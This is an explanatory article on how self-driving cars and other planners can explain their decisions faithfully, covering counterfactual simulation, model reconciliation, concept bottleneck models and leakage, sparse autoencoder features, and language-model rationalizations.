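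The answer "slower than us" shows the risk of relying on correlation. If the car stays behind vehicle 1, it has to slow to the same speed, but if it changes lanes, it can keep going. So vehicle 1 may be slower than the car partly because the car changed lanes, in which case an effect of the manoeuvre is given as its cause. "Vehicle 1 is braking" doesn't have this problem, since vehicle 1 would brake for its turn whether or not the car changed lanes.

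### How experts and volunteers judged the answers

The researchers tested CEMA in four simulated scenarios, including a roundabout and a merge into a line of waiting cars. Its answers agreed with explanations by IGP2's developers. These explanations are a reasonable standard because the developers know their planner well, but at least one of them also worked on CEMA. A stricter test would be to change the cited cause in a fresh run and see whether the car acts differently. The researchers also added traffic to the lane-change scenario until it had 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of which made no difference to the car, and CEMA still found the main causes.

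The researchers compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by the 54 people in the blue-car study. For each scenario, they mixed 25 of the better human explanations with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then looked at two scenarios each and, for each scenario, rated how well ten randomly chosen explanations explained the car's actions. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3 out of 5. The human ones scored slightly lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers didn't mark which explanations came from the car.

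Half of these participants rated their trust in self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other half did so afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale in the second group, but that group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the comparison can't show that CEMA's caused the whole difference. Trust was low in both groups, and several participants commented that they would rather the cars drove more cautiously. An explanation such as "stopping to give way would have taken longer" may accurately report the car's reason and still not reassure them.

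These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The best argument that CEMA's explanations are faithful is that it produces them from simulations of what the planner would do.

### Agents with goals that somebody wrote down

Some programs can answer "why?" without running simulations because programmers have given them explicit goals. A belief-desire-intention agent stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it is carrying out. The goals and plans form a tree, in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it, with conditions attached. To explain an action, software works back up the tree from that action and collects the goals it served, the conditions that made it possible, and the options that were unavailable or less attractive.

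Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends this to questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?" Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can use a staff card to get some in the kitchen, visit a colleague's office if Ann is in, or go to a shop if it has money. It fetches its own staff card. The full answer to "why?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
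- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer includes only two parts of the full answer, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. It omits the rest because those parts don't help explain the choice between the two cards. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees and found that the contrastive answers stayed about the same length once the full answers had more than ten parts.

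A taxi built this way might explain that it stopped down the street instead of outside the passenger's door because a van was parked there. That explanation is faithful if the program checked for a free space before choosing where to stop. An explanation that cites a preference is less certain to be faithful. Winikoff's basic method infers that the agent preferred the option it chose to the others that were available. If a programmer had let the agent choose at random, the explanation would cite a preference that didn't exist.

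Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. People who got contrastive answers trusted the systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than people who got full answers. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation. Participants preferred contrastive answers in two of the six scenarios and full answers in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

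In one scenario where participants preferred the full answer, the shorter, contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suggests that people may not have expected a toss, and the contrastive answer did not mention that the pancake was ready to flip. If a taxi wrongly guesses which alternative a passenger had in mind, its answer can likewise leave out what the passenger wanted to know. Winikoff proposes letting people say what they expected.

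### Correcting the passenger's picture of the situation

Sometimes a plan looks odd only because the passenger doesn't know something. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, a blog post about XAVI, describes an imaginary commuter who objects that there is a better route. The car replies that it considered that route, but diversions there have been causing huge delays. The reply gives the commuter the missing fact without describing how the planner works.

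Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a definition. The planner has a model of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The listener has a different picture of that model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's picture, and it is complete if the plan becomes the best one available in the corrected version:

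cost of the plan = lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal

Both costs are calculated in the corrected model. The researchers call the shortest set of corrections that achieves this a minimally complete explanation.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. Someone who knows none of this sees Fetch pick up a block, tuck in its arm and drive off, and wonders why it tucked in the arm. This person's model of the robot lacks three facts, but adding just one, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make sense of the plan.

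A short explanation can stop working later, though. If the person learned that the robot also has to crouch, but not that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, the plan would look wrong again. The researchers therefore define a longer kind of explanation that further corrections can't invalidate.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people explain things this way. Participants took the part of a rescue robot and justified its routes by marking corrections on a colleague's outdated map. Twelve of them had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The task steered participants towards corrections, so it doesn't show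 that people would explain routes this way unprompted. Many also added notes in their own words, and participants were less sure that the corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

Several explanations can also tie for shortest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

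The 2017 method assumes that the software already has the listener's model of the task, and that the listener can find the best plan as well as the planner can. An autonomous taxi has little information on what its passenger believes about the road. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes treating the person's question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the passenger asks "Why not take the bridge?", the planner produces a route that uses the bridge, and the passenger can compare it with the original route.

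A more serious problem arises when the planner is wrong, because in model reconciliation every correction has to agree with the planner's model. If a taxi brakes because its software has labelled a shadow as a pedestrian, a passenger who sees an empty road is right, but the method would "correct" the passenger by reporting a pedestrian. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the listener could then correct the robot, but they leave this to further dialogue.

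### When either of two causes would be enough

Removing one factor at a time has the same weakness as covering one pedestrian at a time in a camera image. If two cars were coming towards the taxi at the invented junction, and the planner would brake for either, it would still brake if only one were removed.

Random variation handles this case better. Suppose each car is present in half of the simulations, independently of the other, and the taxi brakes for nothing else. The taxi always brakes when the first car is present, and brakes half the time when it is absent, because the second car is there in half of those simulations. The first car therefore raises the probability of braking by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the second. CEMA also varies the traffic at random, but it changes what the vehicles do rather than whether they are present.

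However, the result depends on how often each factor appears in the simulations. If the second car is present in 90% of them, the difference made by the first falls to 0.1. The answer might then omit the first car, even though it would have been enough to make the taxi brake.

In the opposite case, a decision needs two causes together. Suppose the taxi brakes only if a car is coming and the road is wet. The road is wet in 90% of the simulations, and a car is coming in 20%. When a car is coming, the taxi brakes in 90% of cases, and otherwise it never does, so the car makes a difference of 0.9. When the road is wet, the taxi brakes in 20% of cases, and otherwise it never does, so the wet road makes a difference of 0.2. The answer would be the oncoming car, although the taxi wouldn't have braked for it on a dry road.

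A person would probably explain it this way, since people tend to mention whatever is unusual. Gyevnar and colleagues based CEMA on psychological research suggesting that people choose causes by imagining alternatives and noticing what accompanies the outcome. An engineer who wants to stop the taxi braking so often on wet roads would need to know both causes.

### When the simulation doesn't match the road

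A simulator may predict other drivers badly. To test for this, CEMA's developers gradually evened out the probabilities of the behaviours IGP2 predicted for each vehicle, until they were about equal. The weights changed little. This is encouraging, but IGP2 predicted at most three paths for each vehicle, so the test doesn't cover a driver who takes a path it didn't predict.

The simulator may also lack whatever made the car act. If a taxi stopped because of a radar fault, a simulator containing only the planner could not reproduce the fault. Engineers could catch many such cases by first running the simulation with nothing changed. If the simulated taxi hardly ever brakes, they shouldn't trust any explanation of the braking from that simulator.

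Mistakes in perception are harder to catch this way. A simulation starts from the car's own record of the scene, so if the software has labelled a shadow as a pedestrian, the simulation contains a pedestrian. When the pedestrian is removed, the simulated taxi doesn't brake, so the program's explanation is that the taxi braked because someone was in the road. That correctly identifies what the planner depended on, even though nobody was there. This couldn't happen in CEMA's tests because the researchers gave the car accurate information about the position and speed of every vehicle.

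### When nobody wrote down the goals

A belief-desire-intention agent can cite its goals because programmers wrote them in. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), most such agents also rely on plans set in advance. A network trained to drive from examples may have no explicit goals or plans to cite.

Simulation can still answer some questions. CEMA needs only a model that can simulate what happens next, and its developers say a trained policy could serve as that model. Engineers could run the policy with and without an oncoming car and compare how often it brakes.

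*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of trained policies. A language model receives a question and runs experiments in a simulator, where it can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one behave differently. It drafts an explanation after each experiment and can continue for up to ten rounds. When asked about a lane change, one model reported that the car stayed in its lane if vehicle 1 was removed or didn't make its manoeuvre. Each removal takes out only one vehicle, so AXIS could miss overlapping causes.

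The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenarios, with another language model as the judge. The judge rated each model's explanations 0.23 to 0.64 points higher for correctness, on a five-point scale, when the model had used the simulator. The judge also tried to pick the car's next action from four options. It was right 53% of the time with no explanation, 73% with AXIS explanations by GPT-4.1, and 45% with those by DeepSeek-V3. The error margins were about 11 points, so DeepSeek's explanations may have made no real difference.

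These results probably overstate how good AXIS's explanations are, because the researchers counted only the best-scoring round for each explanation. They accept that a language model is a biased judge and plan to test AXIS with people. The cars in their scenarios also used planners that search through options, so the results don't show how well AXIS would explain an end-to-end network.

The purpose of a learned manoeuvre is harder to identify. Travel time is one of the terms in IGP2's score, so "to save time" states a factor that counted in favour of changing lanes. A network trained on recordings of human drivers may have no such term. Even if changing lanes saved four seconds in simulation, the network might only be copying a human habit, as it might when it slows down near parked police cars.

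An engineer could test the explanation that the network changed lanes "to save time" by slowing the traffic in the other lane, so that changing lanes would make the trip slower. If the network still changed lanes, the explanation would be a poor one. If it stayed in its lane, that would be some evidence that time had mattered, even though nobody had written it down as a goal.

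## Planners that decide through named concepts

A network trained on recordings of human drivers may have no goals that anyone wrote down, but engineers can still make it decide using concepts people understand. They list concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and rebuild the network so that its choice of path depends only on how strongly each concept applies. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), and its test in a real car with a planner from the driverless-car company Motional. The work first appeared as a preprint, and Nature published it in September 2026.

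### Replacing the last layer

Motional's planner works from a list of objects, a map and a route, which other software supplies. It condenses this scene into a set of numbers, *h*, and generates candidate trajectories *τ*₁ to *τ*ₖ. For each candidate, an encoder *E* combines the scene and the trajectory into another set of numbers, and a final layer *R* turns these into a score:

*r*ᵢ = *R*(*E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ))

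The car follows the trajectory with the highest score. The researchers trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a scoring rule that ranks what the experts did above the alternatives. A high score therefore means a trajectory resembles human driving, but the score alone doesn't show in what way.

CW-Net replaces *R* with two new layers. A classifier *C* estimates how strongly each concept applies, and a new scoring layer *R′* receives only those estimates:

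*c*ᵢ = *C*(*E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ))

*r′*ᵢ = *R′*(*c*ᵢ)

The researchers trained these two layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned from scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". There were 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The scoring layer learned to match the original planner's choices. Its penalty for each example was −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the layer gave to the original planner's choice. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1.

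In simulation, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, differing by less than 1% on every measure. Its labels were much less accurate. The preprint gives an average precision of 23% (the share of applied labels that were correct) and an average recall of 77% (the share of scenes deserving a label that received it). If "close to cyclist" matched these averages, then for every 100 scenes with a cyclist nearby, CW-Net would correctly label 77 and wrongly apply the label to about 258 scenes without one.

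### Finding the concept that made the difference

Suppose there are only two concepts, and the scoring layer multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results.

| Trajectory | "Approaching stopped vehicle" (weight 2) | "Close to another vehicle" (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The car stops. If an engineer sets the first concept to zero for both trajectories, continuing scores higher, 0.4 to 0.2. If the engineer sets only the second to zero, stopping still scores higher, 1.4 to 0.6. So the stop depended on "approaching stopped vehicle". The engineer can work this out without simulating any traffic, because the final choice is a short sum.

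The dashboard in the test car showed each concept as a percentage, but only for the trajectory the planner had chosen. Here it would show 70% and 20%, and a driver would be right to assume that the larger number explained the stop, but in other cases that assumption would be wrong. Suppose stopping has values of 0.7 and 0.5, for a score of 1.9, and continuing has 0.75 and 0.2, for a score of 1.7. The dashboard would show 70% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 50% for "close to another vehicle". Removing the first concept would leave scores of 0.5 for stopping and 0.2 for continuing, so the car would still stop. Removing only the second would leave 1.4 for stopping and 1.5 for continuing, so the car would continue. The first concept applies about equally to both trajectories, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

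A dashboard would have to compare the two trajectories to show why the car stopped rather than continued. CW-Net already calculates the concept values for every candidate trajectory, so the designers could add this comparison.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. Accounts differ about where the tests took place. According to the preprint, all of them were on a closed course or private lot, and MIT News also describes a private track. Tomov (2026), who works for Motional and helped lead the research, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. MIT News mentions Las Vegas only as the place where the researchers captured driving situations for online studies, which may account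 for the difference. Tomov adds that the planner was an early experimental version with notable gaps.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard pointed to "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. The driver took over and moved the car further from them. The percentage fell, and the car began to drive itself again.

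This was the weakest of the three tests. It used a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier ran alongside the original planner and the planner ignored its output, so the percentage could have risen and fallen with the car's behaviour without influencing it. Moving the car may also have changed more than its distance from the parked cars, such as its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner experiment.

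In another test, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the dashboard showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. With the cone removed, the car stopped in the same place. The curves for the concept and for the car's speed barely changed, differing from the earlier ones by 1.12 and 1.6 on a measure that averaged more than 200 for random events.

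Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it. This didn't establish that the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the stop, because the researchers changed the road without manipulating the concept itself. CW-Net's design partly supports that explanation, since in this test the planner's choice had to go through the concepts. An engineer could test it directly by replaying the stop with that one concept held near zero and checking whether the planner chose to continue.

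Even if it did, the explanation would correctly describe the planner's processing but wrongly indicate that there was a vehicle on the road. Kenny and colleagues call it causally faithful because the planner stopped as if for a vehicle. The planner could not have reported its mistake at the time, because it would presumably have driven on if it had detected that there was no vehicle. CW-Net also cannot explain the mistake, since the researchers concede that it can show that a scene resembles its training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why it treats the scene that way.

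In the last test, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had good reason to think it was responding to the cyclist. But the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

The driver was right to be careful. The researchers later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs to account for cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because separate, rule-based safety systems overrode them.

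No concept in CW-Net could have explained why the car stopped, because the concepts explain the planner's decisions and a backup system made this one. A full answer would have been something like "The planner's path would have hit the cyclist, so a backup system braked." To give that answer, the car would need both the concepts and a record of which system was in charge.

The low percentage was still useful, though ambiguous. The planner could have been ignoring the cyclist or responding under another concept, perhaps "close to another vehicle", and only the later analysis showed which. It is also hard to know how much the dashboard contributed to the driver's caution, since this was one person's behaviour over a series of runs, and people become more careful for other reasons.

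### What the online study measured

To see whether other people would respond the same way, the researchers recreated the key events of the three tests online for 120 participants. For each event, one group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one, so that both groups had about the same amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea, for example that the cone had stopped the car.

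Agreement averaged 3.37 in the group with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 in the other group. The gap was about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind.

The explanations clearly made people doubt a wrong answer. But these participants had also just received a rival answer, and "approaching stopped vehicle" would probably weaken anyone's belief in the cone whether or not it was true. The study can't separate the effect of a faithful explanation from that of a plausible one, because it had no third group that received a specific but false explanation.

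MIT News reports that in larger online studies CW-Net significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. Prediction is a harder test than the one in the preprint, because someone may correctly reject the idea that the cone stopped the car and still not know where the car will stop next.

### A percentage beside a label

"Approaching stopped vehicle: 70%" is internal state, just as a box around a pedestrian is. A planner may ignore the box, but in the full version of CW-Net the scoring layer receives only the concepts. A viewer who knows this can be sure that the decision depended on some of the percentages, but can't tell which ones. The percentages are a better-labelled state display, and they become an explanation when someone adds a comparison with the alternative. For example, the car stopped rather than continued because "approaching stopped vehicle" was 0.7 for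 one trajectory and 0.3 for the other.

It is more doubtful whether they are reasons. In the worked example, the first concept favours stopping by 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8, and the second favours continuing by 0.2. This looks like weighing one consideration against another, and a functionalist might accept it as a simple case of acting for a reason. Kenny and colleagues write as if it were one, in a sample explanation that begins "I chose to stop based on recognizing that".

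CW-Net's explanation doesn't include a purpose, and the passenger fills in "to avoid a crash" without noticing the gap. "There is a stopped vehicle ahead" is a good reason to stop for somebody who wants to avoid hitting it, but the scoring layer has no term for collisions. It learned its weights by copying a planner that had learned to copy people. Read most literally, the percentage means that this scene and trajectory resemble ones to which people gave that label, and that the original planner tended to favour such trajectories. A judge who cites a precedent also relies on resemblance, and we count that as a reason, but we can ask the judge why the precedent applies, and CW-Net cannot answer that question.

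### Hidden information in the concepts

CW-Net is related to a family of programs called concept bottleneck models. As Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define them, one part, *g*, turns an input *x* into concept values *ĉ*, and a second part, *f*, uses only those values to produce an answer *ŷ*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

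A program that identifies birds might first estimate whether a bird has black wings and is medium-sized, then use those estimates to name the species. If an estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and get a new answer.

The main objection to such models is that a concept value can contain more than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. Parisini and colleagues define the most important kind with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *c*ᵢ is the true label for a concept and *y* is the correct answer, the concept leaks when:

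*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) > *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)

In words, the model's value for the concept is more informative about the answer than the truth about the concept would be.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". After all the 4s and 5s were removed, both concepts were false for every remaining picture, so a program that relied on them should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time because the concept values were probabilities, which varied with how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a very low probability of "is a 4" contains a hint about which digit it is.

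Leakage can also make up for a concept missing from the list. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three facts, but the model had concepts for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. The concept model scored 0.999, because training had encoded information about the third fact in its two concepts.

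In a car, this could produce an explanation that passes the test for faithfulness and is still misleading. A planner with no concept for pedestrians might learn in training to raise the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.50 to 0.55 whenever somebody steps off the kerb, and its scoring layer might learn to brake at 0.55. The dashboard would then show 55% beside "approaching stopped vehicle", although the car was braking for a pedestrian. If an engineer put the value back to 0.50, the car wouldn't brake. This test would show that the decision depended on the number, but not that the number was labelled correctly.

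There is reason to suspect that CW-Net leaks. Its concept values are continuous and its two new layers were trained together, both of which make leakage more likely, according to Parisini and colleagues. It also drove as well as the original, although its driving should suffer if most of the labels it applies are wrong and the scoring layer relies on what they mean. This isn't proof, because the scoring layer uses the exact values rather than a yes or no, so a value that is slightly too high may count as a wrong label without harming the driving.

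The design gives another reason to think that the concept values contain more than their labels describe. The training labels describe types of scene, and all the candidate trajectories at a given moment belong to the same scene. If each concept recorded only the type of scene, every trajectory would get the same score and the planner would have no basis for choosing. So the values must also contain information about the trajectory. Some labels may already imply this information, since whether a car is "approaching" a stopped vehicle depends on its path as well as on the vehicle. But that explanation is less convincing for "close to cyclist" when two paths pass the cyclist at the same distance and one is merely smoother. If the planner prefers the smoother path, the concept values must reflect smoothness, which no label mentions.

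### Stopping the leak or living with it

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses. When *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applied this remedy to artificial data in which the concepts were useless by design, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have. The remedy is only partial, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the data. It would also leave many of a planner's candidate trajectories tied, because two yes-or-no concepts allow only four different scores.

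Training the concepts separately, so that they can't adapt to the final task, doesn't solve the problem either. The program that reached 69% on odd and even digits had learned its concepts before it was given the task. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unlabelled value to represent whatever the concept list had left out, but it didn't reliably capture the missing concept.

Engineers can at least try to measure leakage, though *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that it can be hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as surplus accuracy:

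leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

If perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow 80% accuracy and a model reaches 88%, the extra eight points came from leakage. In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reported a model that showed no sign of leakage in two tests, while an older type of model leaked strongly. One test shuffles the concepts, which should reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on their meaning to chance, or 10% when there are ten possible answers. The tests used small pictures of everyday things rather than traffic scenes, but they suggest that leakage isn't inevitable. Engineers could adapt both measures to a planner by measuring how often the true concepts would be enough to pick the trajectory it picked.

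A different reply is that some leakage is worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that in practice no list of concepts is complete, so a model that can use nothing else will often be wrong. In the paper's main example, identifying bird species with only 22 concepts, a model restricted to those concepts was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that also had 500 unnamed values.

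Models like the second one often ignore their concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalized the model for wrong answers it gave when it received the true value of every concept. The model then used its concepts much as a strict model would. For each species, its five most important concept values included an average of 4.3 of the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than one from a model that is usually wrong.

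This is persuasive for birds, and a car should not drive worse just to explain itself better. But a passenger asks about one particular stop, not about how a model behaves on average. If the car braked because of one of the 500 unnamed values, the screen would still show the 22 named ones, and the passenger would take the most plausible one as the reason. A partial explanation is safe only if it comes with some indication of how much it leaves out. In a model that keeps its named and unnamed values apart, engineers could provide this by removing all the unnamed values and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, the explanation should state that the braking depended on unnamed values.

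### Features nobody chose in advance

All these models start with a list of concepts that people drew up. Researchers can also start with a trained network and look for patterns in its activations that they can name. In 2026 two groups did this for end-to-end driving networks with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

The idea is to rewrite a long list of activations, *x*, as a combination of a few recurring patterns:

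*x* ≈ *Dz*

Each column of *D* is a pattern, usually called a feature, and *z* records how strongly each feature is present. Training makes *Dz* as close as possible to *x* while forcing most of the numbers in *z* to be zero. A feature that is active in only some scenes is easier to name than an activation that is always active. To name a feature, the researchers look for what is common to the scenes in which it is most active.

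Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to two planners, each of which scores many candidate trajectories. Several features were active when there was a car ahead, and they differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. The paper separates how active a feature is from how much it contributes to the score of the chosen trajectory, since the two can differ. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was active enough that a display of active features would have listed it prominently, but the car went straight on and the feature lowered that trajectory's score.

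They also found that removing the rear camera's images from one planner's input didn't change its features at all. A passenger screen could have accurately shown a lorry coming up behind, but those images would have had no effect on what the planner did.

The other planner calculates separate scores for goals such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Features for a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network had learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means there is a junction or a light. So even a score named "traffic light compliance" may partly depend on something other than traffic lights, and the sentence "The car slowed for the light" could be wrong even though it came from the right part of the network.

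The researchers then tested what the features do by switching some of them off. Without an autoencoder, the planner's overall driving score was 0.524 out of 1. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score to 0.496, because *Dz* only approximates *x*. Setting three features to zero raised it to 0.593. The car stayed within the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

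This is good evidence that the features affect the driving, and it required no retraining. It is less helpful to a passenger, because Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence on the scores, not for any recognised meaning. They could report that switching the features off made the car more cautious, but not what the car had been responding to.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested both how the road affects a planner's features and how those features affect the driving. Their planner uses one front camera, the car's recent motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Groups of its features matched these instructions with 98% accuracy, which is expected because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers combined the same images with different instructions and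 recent motions, the instruction and motion accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features. The camera image, alone or in combination with them, accounted for the other third.

To isolate the effect of the image, they edited it with AI software and kept everything else the same. They turned green lights red and added stop signs and pedestrians. In one scene, turning the light red sharply altered a handful of features and changed the planned trajectory from driving on to stopping. Next, they left the images unedited and strengthened individual features to see whether the planner braked harder.

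If a feature stood for something like "red light, so stop", the red light should make it more active, and making it more active should strengthen the braking. The two effects pointed in the same direction for 61% of the features and edits that Gagvani and colleagues compared, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between the sizes of the two effects was 0.17, so how strongly a feature responded to an edit was a poor predictor of its effect on braking. They acknowledge that some features that respond to the image "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

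Some of the mismatch may come from the edits. In one failed example, the software added a stop sign in an odd place and deleted some parked cars. The researchers also compared the planner's trajectories with recordings instead of letting it drive, so they couldn't see what would happen after the car acted on a changed plan. Even so, the result is a reason not to name a feature after the scenes that activate it and then offer that name as the cause of what the car did.

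Individual features can be much more dependable. Turning up feature 137 increased the planned braking in each of the 64 scenes where it was most active. But telling a passenger that the car braked because its "braking feature" was high would barely explain why it braked. To give a better explanation, an engineer would have to find out what on the road activates feature 137 and check that that thing was present when the car braked.

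## Explanations written by language models

Finding out what one feature of a driving network responds to takes an engineer considerable work, but a language model can turn a description of a traffic scene into a fluent explanation in about a second. Whether that explanation is faithful depends largely on the language model's role in the driving.

In some designs, a separate program explains a decision that the planner has already made. Its explanation is a post hoc rationale, because the program took no part in the decision. In other designs, one network produces both the words and the trajectory, and its developers often present the words as the reasoning behind the driving.

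### Learning from people who think aloud

*Rationalization* (2017), by Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues, describes an early post hoc explainer for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. A program had learned to play the game by trial and error. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud while they played, and paired each remark with the position on the board and the move. They then trained a neural network on these pairs, much as translation software learns from pairs of sentences. When the program moved the frog, the network produced something a person might say after making that move, perhaps that it was waiting for a gap in the traffic.

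The researchers defined rationalization as explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had done the same thing. They did not present the explanations as a record of how the program chose its moves. If they had replaced the playing program with one that moved at random, the second network would have produced the same words for the same move in the same position.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues applied this approach to driving in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Their dataset, BDD-X, contains nearly 7,000 videos of people driving. Annotators watched the videos and wrote down what the driver did and why, for about 26,000 actions. The annotators were not the drivers, so the reasons they gave are guesses. If a driver slowed down to read a street sign and the light then turned red, an annotator would probably have written that the driver slowed because of the light.

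Kim and colleagues knew that a network trained on such text could produce rationalizations. To connect the explanations to the driving decisions, they trained the explaining network to attend to the same regions of the image as the driving network. This makes the text more likely to mention something in those regions, but a region can receive attention without affecting the decision.

Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, studied the human-written explanations in BDD-X. They had three copies of a GPT model sort each explanation into one of 32 kinds of driving situation and vote on the result. The outcome matched human labels 91% of the time. They found that vocabulary varied with the situation, but that people built their explanations from a small number of grammatical patterns. They also point out that a driver's action often has several causes and that the main one is hard to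 identify.

These findings could help a company make its cars' explanations sound familiar. They also suggest that this is easy to do without any information about the planner. A program that recognises the situation can pick the usual reason and phrase it in the usual way.

### Right about the road, wrong about the driver

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a post hoc explainer for a simulated car whose passenger can ask it to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. Networks trained by reinforcement learning control the car's speed. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interprets the passenger's request, judges whether the car's action conflicts with it, and explains any conflict.

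The driving network receives eight numbers: the request, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian crossing the street. It then picks one of seven changes in speed, from −3 to +3 metres per second. The language model uses these inputs and the chosen action to judge whether there is a conflict.

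Suppose the passenger has asked to go fast, but the car slows by 2 metres per second as it approaches a red light where another car is waiting. The language model explains that the car is slowing down because the light is red. This could go wrong as follows:

1. The driving network receives the red light and the stationary car as inputs at the same time.
2. In training, it may have learned to brake for stationary cars and to give the light's colour very little weight.
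3. Its output is −2, which doesn't indicate which input mattered.
4. The language model receives the same facts about the road, along with the −2. Text about driving is full of cars stopping at red lights, so it cites the light.

The light is red and cars should stop for it, but the sentence gives the wrong reason for the braking. The passenger's car would have braked for the other car even if the light had been green.

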